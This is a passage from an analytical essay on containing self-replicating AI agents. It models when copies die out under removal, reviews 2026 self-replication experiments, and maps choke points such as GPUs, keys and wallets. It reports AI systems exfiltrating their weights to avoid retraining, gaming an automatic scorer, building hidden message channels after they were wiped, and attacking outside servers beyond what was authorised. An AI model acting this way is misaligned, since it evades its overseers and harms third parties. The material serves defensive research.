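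The example bears on Reid and colleagues' argument that no party can enforce a shutdown of an agent population that is replicating in the wild. They are right that nobody has authority over all the hosts, but extinction does not require that authority. The removal rate b includes every cause of loss, such as owners reinstalling their computers, hosting companies closing unpaid accounts, and models going out of service. If these losses together outpace copying, the population dies out.

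### How long the last copies take

If copying has stopped completely, the average time until the last of n copies disappears is:

(1/b) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), or about (ln n + 0.58)/b

Here ln n is the natural logarithm of n. The formula adds up the waiting times between removals. With 1,000 copies, the first removal comes quickly because any of them could be the one removed. When only one is left, the average wait for its removal is 1/b.

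As with Baran's salvos, the starting number of copies has little effect on how long removal takes, and the last few take up much of the time. If the average copy lasts one day, 1,000 copies take about 7.5 days to clear and a million take about 14.4. The last ten of the thousand account for almost three of the 7.5 days.

Copying can delay extinction even when it is too slow to prevent it. In the same example, if the copying rate a is 0.9 times the removal rate b, extinction is still certain, but 1,000 copies take about 52 days to disappear, compared with 7.5 days without copying. Blocking new copies is therefore worthwhile even when responders are already removing copies faster than they appear.

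### Spawning against takedown

Qu and colleagues apply the same comparison of rates to agents that would earn money, rent their own servers and treat each host as disposable. In their view, persistence becomes practical for such agents when "the replication rate exceeds the takedown rate".

The birth-death model supports the threshold, but crossing it does not guarantee survival. If a single agent copies itself 10 per cent faster than responders remove it, the agent and its copies will still probably die out. The replication rate, a, must also count only working copies that can make others, as Qu and colleagues specify. A program that reaches a new host but cannot obtain inference there does not count as a birth. Laboratory tests of self-copying usually measure how often an attempt succeeds, but the replication rate also depends on how many attempts a copy makes and how many suitable hosts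 it can find.

In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) studied the threshold by simulating agents that needed the harness's approval to start others. Each agent made eight requests, and the harness approved each one with a fixed probability. When it approved an average of 0.9 requests per agent, none of the populations reached 100,000. At an average of 1.1, 21 per cent of them did, even though the harness refused about 86 per cent of all requests. The birth-death model has the same threshold of one successor per agent, but it gives one copy only a 9 per cent chance of survival at a ratio of 1.1, because the number of offspring varies more from agent to agent in that model.

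Growth above the threshold can be very fast. With an average of three successors per agent, the populations that escaped typically reached 100,000 agents in 11 generations. Takashita found that a limit on the total number of starts still works. With two successors per agent, about 90 per cent of unlimited populations escaped, but none did under a limit of 4,096 starts. This result is true by definition, because 4,096 starts cannot produce 100,000 agents, but that also makes the limit reliable. Reid and colleagues likewise recommend caps on population and total spending. Somebody must be able to enforce a cap, so it suits a deployment run by an operator but helps little once copies run on strangers' computers.

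### Epidemics on networks

The birth-death model doesn't limit where a new copy can go. Epidemic models add the network. In 1991 Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied them to computer viruses. In White and colleagues' version, an infected computer has some chance each day of infecting another and some chance of being found and cleaned, after which it can catch the virus again. If infection is slower than cleaning, the virus can reach a few machines but soon dies out. The epidemic threshold is the point where the two rates are equal. Above it, the virus may still die out early, but otherwise it spreads until infections and cleanings balance.

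Infection and cleaning come into balance because clean hosts become scarce. If any computer can infect any other, and each infected machine would make five new infections in the time it takes to clean one machine if every target were clean, infections level off at 80 per cent of the computers. At that point four attempts in five hit a machine that is already infected, so each infected machine makes only one new infection in that time.

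By 1995 there were thousands of PC viruses, but fewer than 10 per cent had appeared in an incident among the computers IBM monitored. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes the rarity of most viruses partly to many of them being below the threshold. The ability to copy itself is therefore not enough to make a program hard to remove.

*The Effect of Network Topology on the Spread of Epidemics* (Ganesh, Massoulié and Towsley, 2005) later calculated how the threshold depends on the network's layout. In its model, an infected host infects each neighbour at a rate c and recovers at a rate b. The threshold depends on the network's spectral radius, ρ, which measures how quickly the number of possible routes through the network grows with each extra step. If every host has four neighbours, ρ is 4. In a star with 100 outer hosts, ρ is 10, although the average host has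 only about two links, because infections can keep returning through the hub.

If c × ρ is less than b, the infection dies out quickly. On a network of n hosts, the average time is at most:

(ln n + 1)/(b − c × ρ)

With no copying, c is zero and this becomes (ln n + 1)/b, very close to the clearing time above. In the network with four neighbours per host, suppose a copy spreads to each neighbour once every ten days on average. Then c × ρ is 0.4 per day, and responders can be sure the copies will die out quickly if the average copy lasts less than two and a half days.

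The links in Baran's network carried messages between stations, while these links show which hosts a copy can spread to. On the open internet, a copy can try almost any host but can make only a limited number of attempts a day. If it makes *a* new copies per day in total, spread evenly over every host, then *c* × *ρ* equals *a*, and the condition is again that *a* must be less than *b*. The layout matters more when copies can reach only a few hosts, such as the other machines on an office network.

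A population in the plain birth-death model can grow forever, but one on a finite network always dies out eventually, because at some point removals will by chance outpace copying for long enough. *Extinction times for a birth-death process with weak competition* (2012) finds the same for populations that compete for room. Eventual extinction doesn't help if it takes too long, and *Analysis and Control of Epidemics* (2015) reports that when infection is strong enough, the expected time to extinction grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

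Suppose the average copy lasts a day, any host can infect any other, and copying would be twice as fast as removal if every target were uninfected. With 20 hosts, about ten are infected at a time, and the population lasts 68 days on average before chance removes every copy. With 100 hosts, about 50 are infected at a time, and the population lasts more than 300,000 years on average.

### Hidden copies, backups and slow responders

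All these models assume that every copy is equally likely to be removed, but in practice some are much harder to find. Suppose that a scanner finds 990 of 1,000 copies and responders remove, on average, half of the remaining visible ones each day. After 15 days there is a 97 per cent chance that no visible copies remain, but the ten that the scanner missed will still be running. More rounds with the same scanner will not find them. A low count may also reflect too little searching rather than few copies. The surge of reports before 6 March 1992 included infections that had gone unnoticed for days or weeks.

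Stored copies can also restart a population after it has died out. Cadotte models the general problem of an outside source, in which an authorised population of agents keeps producing unauthorised ones. Responders remove the unauthorised agents so quickly that each leaves fewer than one successor on average, and every unauthorised line eventually dies out. The total number of unauthorised agents can still grow without limit if the authorised population keeps growing and producing new ones.

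The same equation works for backups. If U is the number of unauthorised copies this week, r is the number that each leaves to the next week, counting itself if it survives, and F is the number of new arrivals, then:

next week's number = r × U + F

When r is less than one and F is constant, the number of copies settles at F/(1 − r). For example, if r is 0.8 and restored backups bring back ten copies a week, the population settles at 50. Removing copies faster would lower this figure, but only ending the supply of restored copies would bring it to zero.

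The assumption that responders always remove the same share of copies is also doubtful, because a team may be able to clean only a fixed number of hosts a day. If the limit is 50 and each copy makes a new one every ten days, removals equal new copies at a population of 500. A population of 400 shrinks and one of 600 grows. Without any removals, the population would double in about a week, so a short delay at the start can let it grow past 500.

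Defenders may learn to recognise the agent or close the flaw through which it enters. In the IBM model, a cleaned computer can be infected again, but *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, by Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié, considers the case in which it cannot. In that case, if recovery is fast enough and the outbreak starts small, the total number of hosts ever infected stays small. Even a faster outbreak eventually runs out of hosts unless it finds a new way in. Agents might find one, since Qu and colleagues expect fully self-sovereign agents to change their methods in response to countermeasures. If defenders and agents both adapt, a and b change over time, and an estimate from the first week may be wrong by the fourth.

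### Zero copies or few enough

The last copies take so long to find that responders may be tempted to stop when only a few remain. In the birth-death model, those copies will die out if removal is faster than copying and responders keep up the same effort. If copying is faster, the population will grow large again unless it dies out by chance first.

Cooperation between copies could create a safe number above zero. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) compares agents that try to break into new computers separately with agents that work together on each attempt. Separate agents have no critical size, because a population of any size can grow if each agent succeeds often enough to make up for losses, and shrinks otherwise. Agents that pool their work can search more possibilities, so a larger group succeeds more often. Such a group shrinks below a critical size and grows above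 it, even though no single agent has become more capable.

In their worked example, 16 agents succeed in 10 per cent of their joint attempts, but the population needs 20 per cent to hold steady. Each doubling of the group reduces its chance of failure by about 2.4 per cent, so 10 per cent success needs 16 agents and 20 per cent needs about 463. The general formula is:

critical number = N × ((1 − p)/(1 − s))^(1/β)

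Here N is the size of the tested group, p is its success rate, s is the success rate needed to hold steady, and β measures how much the agents gain from working together. In the example, β is 0.035.

If such a threshold exists, responders can win by reducing the number of copies below it and keeping it there. Baran's measure then becomes useful again, because only agents that can communicate can pool their work. With a critical number of 463, a connected group of 1,000 would grow, but ten isolated groups of 100 would each shrink. Responders could therefore start a decline by breaking the links, without removing any copies.

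The critical number is very uncertain. It is 82 if the required success rate is 15 per cent instead of 20, and about 2,900 if the rate is 25 per cent. Crawley and Tanaka also assume that each success adds new agents in proportion to the size of the group, that the group loses a constant share of its agents, and that hosts do not run short. They present the model as a framework, not a prediction, and do not claim that today's populations are near a threshold. Responders would need to measure how success changes with group size before using the model to choose a safe number.

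The number of copies is only a stand-in for harm. Cadotte notes that the quantity to limit depends on the objective, and might be the peak number of agents, the resources they use, their harmful actions or their total over time. These measures can move in different directions. If new arrivals fall to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of their first level, the number of unauthorised agents in his model approaches zero, but the total, which counts each agent once for every generation it is present, grows without limit. A low count at the end of each month would not show that growth.

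Qu and colleagues reject the idea that self-sustaining agents would be unimportant if they were rare, citing early malware and botnets, which began at the fringe and had lasting effects. These examples show that rare programs can matter, but not all of them do. The Brain virus, for example, was still turning up occasionally in 1995, and nobody needed to find every remaining infected diskette.

A harm threshold makes sense when each copy does a little damage and responders are clearly removing copies faster than new ones appear. If each copy sends a thousand spam messages a day, cutting the number from 10,000 to ten removes 99.9 per cent of the harm, and finding the last ten may not be worth the effort. But if any one copy can use a stolen password to shut down a hospital's computers, ten copies may be almost as dangerous as 10,000. Responders then have to find all ten or change the password.

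## Experiments in which agents copied themselves to other machines

Three experiments published in 2026 give evidence about the copying rate in the birth-death model. They give much less evidence about the removal rate, because nobody removed any copies in two of them.

### How often an attempt succeeds

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), the AI safety group Palisade Research tested whether an agent could break into another computer and install a working model there. Each run used two isolated software environments in place of separate computers. One held the agent, along with a set of model weights and the software for running them. The other held a web application with one deliberate security flaw. The researchers gave the agent a single prompt to get into the second environment and install everything there, and did not intervene after that. A run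 counted as a success if the new copy could answer requests.

The table gives the results for the first target. The success rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Runs refused | Working copies in the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0% | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 14% | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10% | 29 of 36 (81%) |
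| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6% | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 33% | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 56% | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 4% | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0% | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 62% | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19% | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, have open weights and copied themselves in full. The developers of the Claude and GPT models keep the weights private, so those models installed the weights of Qwen3.5-122B instead of their own. The 81 per cent for Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it can install another company's model on a machine it has broken into.

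The earlier Claude models could break into the target machine but seldom got the copied model to work. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs and Opus 4.5 in all 37. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 of 36 runs and completed the task in 29. All of the improvement came from getting better at moving a very large file and starting a model on an unfamiliar machine.

If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 15 per cent of its runs rather than 33. But anyone who holds a model's weights can train the refusals away, so the higher figures better indicate what a criminal could do with an open-weight model.

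The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the component skills for longer. Its benchmark, *RepliBench*, has 86 tasks in 20 families, which cover obtaining money, computing power and model weights, installing the weights elsewhere, and keeping access to the new machine. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives scores for 11 of the families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models passed 60 per cent by the summer of 2025. They did best at obtaining computing power and money, and worst at installing copies and keeping access. AISI judged at the time that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

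None of the posts AISI listed up to 26 October 2026 updates those scores, so the newest scores are more than a year old. They predate the jump that Palisade found at the installation stage, where the models AISI tested had been weak.

RepliBench also tests each skill separately. AISI explains that a model that fails the necessary tasks probably cannot copy itself, but passing them all does not guarantee that it can. If copying takes four steps and an agent has an independent 60 per cent chance of completing each, it completes all four 13 per cent of the time.

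### Copies of copies

Palisade also tested whether the new copies could copy themselves. It saved the machines on which Qwen3.5-122B had installed itself and started each new copy against a second target with a different flaw, and later against a third. The success rate was 19 per cent at the first hop, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. If each copy had only one try, three hops in a row would succeed about once in a thousand starts.

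The evidence that the copies deteriorate is weak. The last two rates come from 10 successes in 114 runs and 6 in 94, so the difference between them could easily be chance. The later copies gained control of their targets more often than the original did, at 94 and 96 per cent against 64 per cent, but they lost more runs while installing the model. Since the target changed at every hop, the results cannot separate the effect of a worse copy from that of a harder machine.

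Palisade then tried a chain of copies outside the laboratory containers. It rented four virtual machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first. Each copy broke into the next machine, installed its weights and harness there, passed on the prompt and started the new copy. The chain made three copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about one every 54 minutes. The last was ready to continue when the researchers stopped it. Distance and a change of hosting company did not stop the chain, but this was a single success, and the researchers had set up each machine so that the agent had information on where to find the next one.

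The Toronto-led worm study, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026), let copies spread in all directions. The researchers built a network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. In each of 15 runs, they started one copy and left it alone for seven days. On average, the worm took control of 23.1 hosts and started copies on 20.4 of them, or 62 per cent of the network. The longest lines of descent reached seven generations.

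The worm spread even though fewer than half of its attempts to take control of a host succeeded. When one copy failed, another could try the same host later with a different approach. Installing a copy succeeded 88 per cent of the time, because the researchers had given the worm special tools for this step after it kept making errors on its own.

The worm needed about five days to reach half of the network, which is slower than older worms that replay a fixed attack. It grew roughly linearly at first, by about three hosts a day, and then slowed. If one copy and ten copies both add three hosts a day, the rate per copy has fallen from three a day to 0.3. This fall is not surprising on a network of 33 hosts, where the copies soon run out of easy targets, but it makes the average rate over a week a poor guide for responders. If they cut the population back to one or two copies and leave the cleaned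 hosts unrepaired, the survivors may return to the faster early rate per copy.

### Removing some of the hosts

The Toronto group claims that "disabling any subset of compromised hosts does not neutralize the worm". The surviving copies are supposed to keep running, divide inference among the remaining GPUs and break into the cleaned hosts again.

This claim follows from the design, but the 15 runs did not test it. The simulated company only observed, so nobody disabled any hosts. The claim is also too strong if taken literally, because only five of the 33 hosts simulated machines with GPUs, and a copy on any other host has to send its requests to a GPU elsewhere. If responders disabled every GPU host that the worm could reach, the other copies would have no model to use.

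The system the researchers ran was more fragile than the one they designed. They did not have enough GPUs to equip every simulated network, so all the copies used a shared pool of 30 GPUs outside the networks. Only the first machine contacted the pool. Every other copy sent its requests to the copy that had created it, which passed them on toward the first machine. In Baran's terms this is a tree, with a redundancy level of one. On this description, disabling a host in the middle would have cut off all its descendants from the pool, and disabling the first machine would have cut off every copy.

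The researchers tested separately whether a copy could set up its own inference on a machine with a real GPU. Starting with administrator access, the agent succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. Both halves of the design therefore work to some extent, but no run combined them and then removed hosts. A worm with several GPU hosts would probably survive the loss of some of them, though nobody has yet shown this.

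The third experiment did include an automatic process that removed copies. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran agents as a service on a cluster, a set of machines under common management. They instructed each agent to keep its service available and warned it that the cluster might cut back running services. The process then kept reducing the number of copies. If an agent started more copies in the same group, the process soon removed those too. To succeed, the agent had to set up a separate group of copies that the process did not target.

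Of the 21 model variants, 18 started at least one extra copy in some runs, but only seven ever set up a separate group. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so most often, in 70 per cent of runs. Mistral Small started extra copies in every run but never escaped the process. In one run, Qwen-2.5-72B repeatedly raised the number of copies to nine while the process kept cutting it. Gemini 2.5 Flash exceeded three copies in 80 per cent of runs but completed the task in only 20 per cent.

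These failures are useful evidence about withdrawal because they show that an agent can make copies without getting beyond the reach of whatever removes them. An agent that refills a group its operator controls uses up resources but is no harder to stop. Even the successful agents stayed on the same cluster, where an administrator could have deleted the new group too, though the experiment had no administrator looking for it. The newest models tested date from about May 2025, so current ones may do much better.

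### Planted weaknesses and absent defenders

Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, objected that Palisade's test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases". According to Landymore, he thought the results might look far less frightening on a company network with even a medium level of monitoring. He also pointed out that sending 100 gigabytes across such a network for every new host would be very noticeable, and expected defenders would almost certainly catch the agent before it got out of control.

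Palisade acknowledges that each of its targets had one easily exploited flaw and no defences, and that the prompt named the target in advance. The Toronto researchers acknowledge that every host in their network had at least one weakness and could reach every other host, and that there was no antivirus software or active firewall. They call such an open network the worst case.

Palisade replies that the same types of flaw appear regularly in real software. It says its main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in, and that other work shows agents are getting better at breaking in. Companies that work with AI move large models around all the time, and the copies varied how they transferred the files, so the noise had no single pattern to look for. The Toronto group argues that the limits apply to its prototype and not to the threat. It deliberately left out any means of concealment,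 which a real attacker would include. It also included three hosts with flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. With published information about those flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

These replies make a convincing case that such copying is possible. An agent that can copy itself onto a poorly defended machine needs only more skill, not a new kind of ability, to copy itself onto a better defended one, and skill is improving quickly. AISI found in 2026 that the leading open-weight models performed on cyber tasks about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But O'Reilly's objection is mostly about speed and detection, and neither group measured how long a copy takes to find a poorly defended host among many well defended ones, or how long it lasts once somebody is looking for it. Palisade itself suspects that the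 main bottleneck is finding vulnerable servers with GPUs.

### From a success rate to a copying rate

This gap is the reason a success rate cannot go straight into the birth-death model. It is only one of four factors that determine how many working successors an average copy leaves:

successors per copy = suitable hosts found per day × chance of success on each × share of new copies that can copy again × average lifetime in days

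Palisade measured the second factor and part of the third. Suppose that a copy succeeds on 33 per cent of hosts, as Qwen3.6-27B did, that each attempt takes an hour and that every new copy can copy itself again. Suppose each copy also lasts ten days, the median time companies take to detect an intruder, according to a figure Palisade cites from the security company Mandiant. If another target is always available, as it was in the laboratory, a copy makes about 80 new copies on average. If it finds only one suitable host every ten days, it makes an average of a third of a copy, and the population dies out.

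The success rate is the same in both cases. The break-even point is one suitable host roughly every three days, and no published success rate shows whether a real agent would find hosts more or less often than that. Palisade warns that copies could appear faster than people can find and remove them, since each takes only 30 to 60 minutes to make, but this holds only while the copies keep finding targets.

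An experiment with active removal would have to measure all four factors together. It could start from a network like Toronto's, but with most hosts well protected so that the agent has to search. Responders would remove copies at a fixed rate in each run, set so that the average copy lasts eight, four, two or one days. The main result would be the average lifetime below which the copies die out.

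How hosts are removed matters as much as how fast. Some runs should disable hosts at random, and others should disable the hosts that supply inference first, which would directly test the Toronto group's claim. The researchers would also need to compare wiping a host with wiping it and repairing the flaw.

The Toronto worm occasionally rewrote its own code, so the researchers checked each host independently instead of relying only on the worm's logs. A removal experiment would need the same checks to count the copies, and a search for stored files that could restart a copy after the count reached zero. It would also need many runs to allow for chance. If a worm died out in all 15 runs, its chance of surviving another could still be as high as 18 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

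### Ability and inclination

Palisade told its agents to copy themselves, the Toronto group built its agent to spread, and Liu and colleagues set a task that was easier to do by copying. The results measure ability, and are weak evidence of whether an agent would copy itself when nobody had asked for copying or for anything it would help with. Liu and colleagues describe the automatic process as an existential threat to the agent, but an agent with orders to keep a service running has a reason to restart that service whether or not it cares about its own survival.

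AISI makes the same distinction about RepliBench, noting that even a perfect score would not mean that a model would try to replicate spontaneously. It reported in December 2025 that it had found no evidence of models doing so. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites an experiment in which researchers provoked attempts under special conditions. They trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given an opportunity, the model copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, depending on the set-up, compared with 0.5 per cent in the control condition.

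Two incidents in July 2026 are relevant here, although in neither did an agent spread copies of itself across the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which agents had open internet access and some of their safety filters were off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. One agent invented several online identities to persuade a programmer to accept malicious code. AISI does not describe self-copying among the main behaviours, and no agent tried to break out of its test environment.

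The other incident was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked. Some took part in experiments that put their own task at risk to get information for the others.

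In both cases the agents were pursuing their tasks in ways nobody had approved. AISI's finding about self-replication still stands, but this makes it less reassuring. An agent could copy itself without any desire to survive, because a second copy would help finish the job or because the job was long and the first copy might not last. Palisade expects this pressure to grow as companies train models for longer tasks. If a person releases a self-copying agent on purpose, the agent's own inclination hardly matters unless it refuses.

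### Self-replication in company safety frameworks

Palisade's paper traces how OpenAI and Anthropic gave self-replication a smaller place in their own rules while these abilities were improving. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy bases the safeguards a model requires on the model's abilities. At first, the ability to replicate autonomously was one trigger for a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. Version 2.0, from October 2024, turned it into a checkpoint, which did not by itself require ASL-3. Version 3.0, from 2026, dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds.

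The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2025, moved self-replication from the dangerous abilities that the company tracks before a release to those that it only researches. A high score on self-replication therefore no longer delays a release.

Palisade's results are a reason to reconsider those decisions, since the success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months. But a stricter rule at either company would address only part of the problem. Palisade's agents installed only the weights of Qwen models, which anyone can download. Anthropic could restrict access to Opus 4.6, the most successful installer in the test, but that would not stop a Qwen copy already running on somebody else's machine.

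## What the copies depend on

Neither Alibaba nor Anthropic can reach a Qwen copy on a stranger's computer, but the copy still needs things it cannot supply for itself. It needs a GPU, which the computer's owner can switch off. It may also need a password, a paid-up hosting account, or somewhere to exchange messages with other copies. Any of these is a choke point if many copies depend on it and one party can cut it off.

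How useful a choke point is to responders depends on who controls it, how fast that party can act, and what the copies could use instead. If a copy can find a substitute within an hour, closing the choke point stops it for an hour at most.

### Inference from a provider

A provider can cancel a copy's key in minutes, but finding the right key can take much longer. Requests from an unauthorised copy may look like any other customer's, and if the key is stolen, they arrive under the victim's name.

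If one provider refuses to serve the copies, they could switch to another. Qu and colleagues list two services, OpenRouter and AI/ML API, that sell access to models for cryptocurrency, so a copy without a bank account could still buy inference. One company's refusal stops the copies for good only if they cannot sign up or pay elsewhere. Their last resort is an open-weight model, which they would have to run on someone's GPU.

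Governments may want the power to force such a refusal. In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. According to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from Lieu's office, it would let officials order AI companies to shut down models that put human life or the economy at risk. An order to a provider would stop every copy that calls the affected model, wherever the hosts are, but would not stop copies that carry their own weights.

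### Three sizes of host

A model's weights have to fit in GPU memory, so its size limits where a copy can run. Qwen3.5-122B has 122 billion weights. At two bytes each they take 244 gigabytes, and engineers can compress them to one byte each, or 122 gigabytes, with little loss of quality. A large data-centre GPU commonly has 80 gigabytes of memory, so even the compressed model needs two.

Qwen3.6-27B takes up 54 gigabytes uncompressed and fits on one such GPU. Compressed to half a byte per weight, it takes up 13.5 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming card, though it may perform somewhat worse. A cheap rented server or a television box has no GPU that could run either model, so it has to send its requests to another machine.

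Machines with two large GPUs are expensive, and many belong to companies that rent them out by the hour. These companies can disconnect a machine within minutes of learning what is on it, and they have a reason to look, because they cannot sell GPU time that has been stolen. Gaming computers are far more numerous and have many separate owners, so no single party can disconnect them all. Manufacturers cannot switch off ordinary chips they have already sold, though they could if the chips needed a renewable licence.

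Baran's question about connections applies again to small hosts that send their requests elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 small hosts rely on five GPU hosts, and each knows the addresses of two of the five, chosen at random. If responders disable three GPU hosts, both hosts are down in three of the ten possible pairs, and about 300 small hosts lose access to their model. Disabling a fourth raises the number to about 600, and disabling the fifth cuts off all 1,000.

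The small hosts would do better if they could pass requests along for one another. A host would then keep working as long as some route led from it to a surviving GPU. The Toronto worm's design relies on this kind of sharing. Baran's measure still applies, except that a host needs to belong to a group that contains a GPU, not necessarily to the largest group. Each surviving GPU also has more work to do. If only one of five equal GPU hosts survives, the small hosts get a fifth of the model time they had before.

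The household devices in Anthropic's warning would escape this dependence only if a capable model became small enough to run on them.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

If Alibaba deleted the Qwen weights from every site it controls, the copies already running would keep working. Each download is a complete copy of the file, and the software that runs the model reads the weights from the host's own disk and never has to contact the publisher. The publisher can withdraw the licence, which matters to a company that follows the law but not to someone already running an illegal copy.

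Deleting the weights from a public site can hinder new copies that fetch them there. A site can take a file down quickly once its staff decide to, but anyone who has the file can upload it again under another name. A site can also block a file by its fingerprint, a short number calculated from the contents, but changing one weight slightly gives the file a new fingerprint without noticeably affecting the model. A copy that already has the weights on its host can also send them directly to the next one, as Palisade's agents did.

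A developer that keeps a model's weights private has a choke point as long as nobody steals them, because it can stop inference on its own machines and block access to the file. Publishing the weights permanently removes this choke point, the only one for which a decision made today cannot be reversed after an incident. The developer can still decline to improve the model, and an old model may fall behind the defenders' tools, but that takes months or years.

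### Credentials, money and messages

Whoever issued a credential can usually cancel it at once. The copies then need to steal, buy or register another. But if a copy has stolen a signing key, the secret a system uses to make credentials it will later accept, the copy can make a new credential whenever responders cancel an old one, until they replace the key.

Cutting off the copies' money is a slower way to stop them, because a hosting company that stops receiving payment may wait until the end of the billing period before it closes the account. Banks can freeze ordinary accounts, but whoever has the key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls it, and Qu and colleagues note that nobody can disable one at the protocol level. Control then depends on the sellers, since the money in a wallet is useless to the copies if no host or model provider will accept it.

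The effect of seizing funds also depends on how the copies share them. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements. The copies can share one wallet, which lets a developer cut off all their funds at once. Each copy can instead have its own wallet, or it can keep a private wallet and pay part of its surplus into one the developer can use. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. Seizing the developer's wallet would stop the copies if it were their only source of funds, but if they also had private wallets, it would only end the developer's income. Seizing funds would not stop a worm that runs on stolen computing power, because it does not need money.

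Copies that work together also need somewhere to exchange messages. Whoever runs the site or server can close it in minutes, but almost anything that two copies can both write to can replace it. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to collaborate on their tasks. They created an account whose name looked the same as an administrator's, with a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin "e". Closing a channel therefore does little to contain the copies unless responders can also watch for the next one.

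### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues describe four levels leading to a fully self-sovereign agent, which pays its own costs and rents its own hosts. Each level removes a point at which the agent could be shut down.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools while a sponsor pays | The sponsor ends the program or revokes its credentials |
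| 2 | Earn enough to cover its costs | Somebody shuts down its host or closes its account |
| 3 | Start replacements on new hosts | Responders remove copies faster than new ones start, or find a measure that works on all of them |
| 4 | Change its methods when a measure works | Responders cut off something that no change of method can replace |

The entry for level 4 goes further than Qu and colleagues do. They describe an agent that no single administrator controls and that adapts as platforms react. But such an agent still needs inference. If only five companies sold inference to anonymous customers, those five would be a choke point for every self-sovereign agent without its own GPU. Qu and colleagues reply to such arguments that central control affects how common these agents are, not whether they can exist. That is fair, but how common they are matters to responders, who would face a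 very different problem with 50 agents than with 50,000.

To move from level 1 to level 2, an agent must expect to earn at least as much over any period as it spends on inference, tools, hosting, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a model, MiniMax M2.5, that costs roughly a dollar an hour to run. Running that model continuously for a week would cost about $168, leaving about $32 of the agent's earnings for everything else.

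Qu and colleagues' main evidence that agents were not ready is now out of date. They cited a 2.5 per cent success rate on the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 at high effort. An agent that can complete about two in five freelance projects to a professional standard can produce work worth paying for.

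An agent still has to find customers, persuade them to pay, and spend less than it earns, none of which the index measures. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes an earlier test that did measure income, in which Claude Opus 4.7 got $5,000, four days and internet access, with instructions to make as much money as possible. In four runs it made nothing. Newer models may do better, but no comparable result for them shows a profit. The obstacle at level 2 is now running the business, including passing the identity checks that freelance sites and banks carry out, rather than the quality of the work.

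### The July 2026 incident

The roughly 700 OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were at level 1. OpenAI ran them all on its own systems, paid for their inference and kept most of their weights private. The activity continued for days even though OpenAI controlled nearly every choke point.

OpenAI's technical report traces the agents' communication back to May. OpenAI kept many agents off the internet but let them install software from Artifactory, a package store on its own network. One agent that could not get a file left a note in the store, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!", and others began to leave notes too. On 26 June, agents in a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym gained administrator access to the store. The next day, a monitoring alert led staff to the message board, but they advised that the test did not have to stop.

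The agents' heavy use of the store made it crash late on 4 July. On 5 July OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI then switched to an empty replacement, and METR reports that this erased all the messages. Testing resumed on 7 July. By 17:00 UTC on 8 July, agents were communicating through the replacement. About six hours later a second channel opened, and it became the main one. The agents put their messages in the names of folders, which they could create with the permissions they needed to install packages.

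These agents were new runs, not survivors from June, and they had no old messages to read. But OpenAI notes that their model had trained while the earlier message board was open. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes reinforced the use of improvised channels. The wipe removed the channel and its contents, but the tendency to build one was probably in the weights. A search for leftover files and accounts, the usual persistence mechanisms, would not have found it.

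Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. By 9 July some had reached the internet through a flaw in the package store. They had also taken over a test application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, and used it as a base. On 11 July they began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. One agent installed a program there that fetched new instructions every five seconds from a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. In under 13 hours the agents went from controlling one server process to having administrative access across several clusters.

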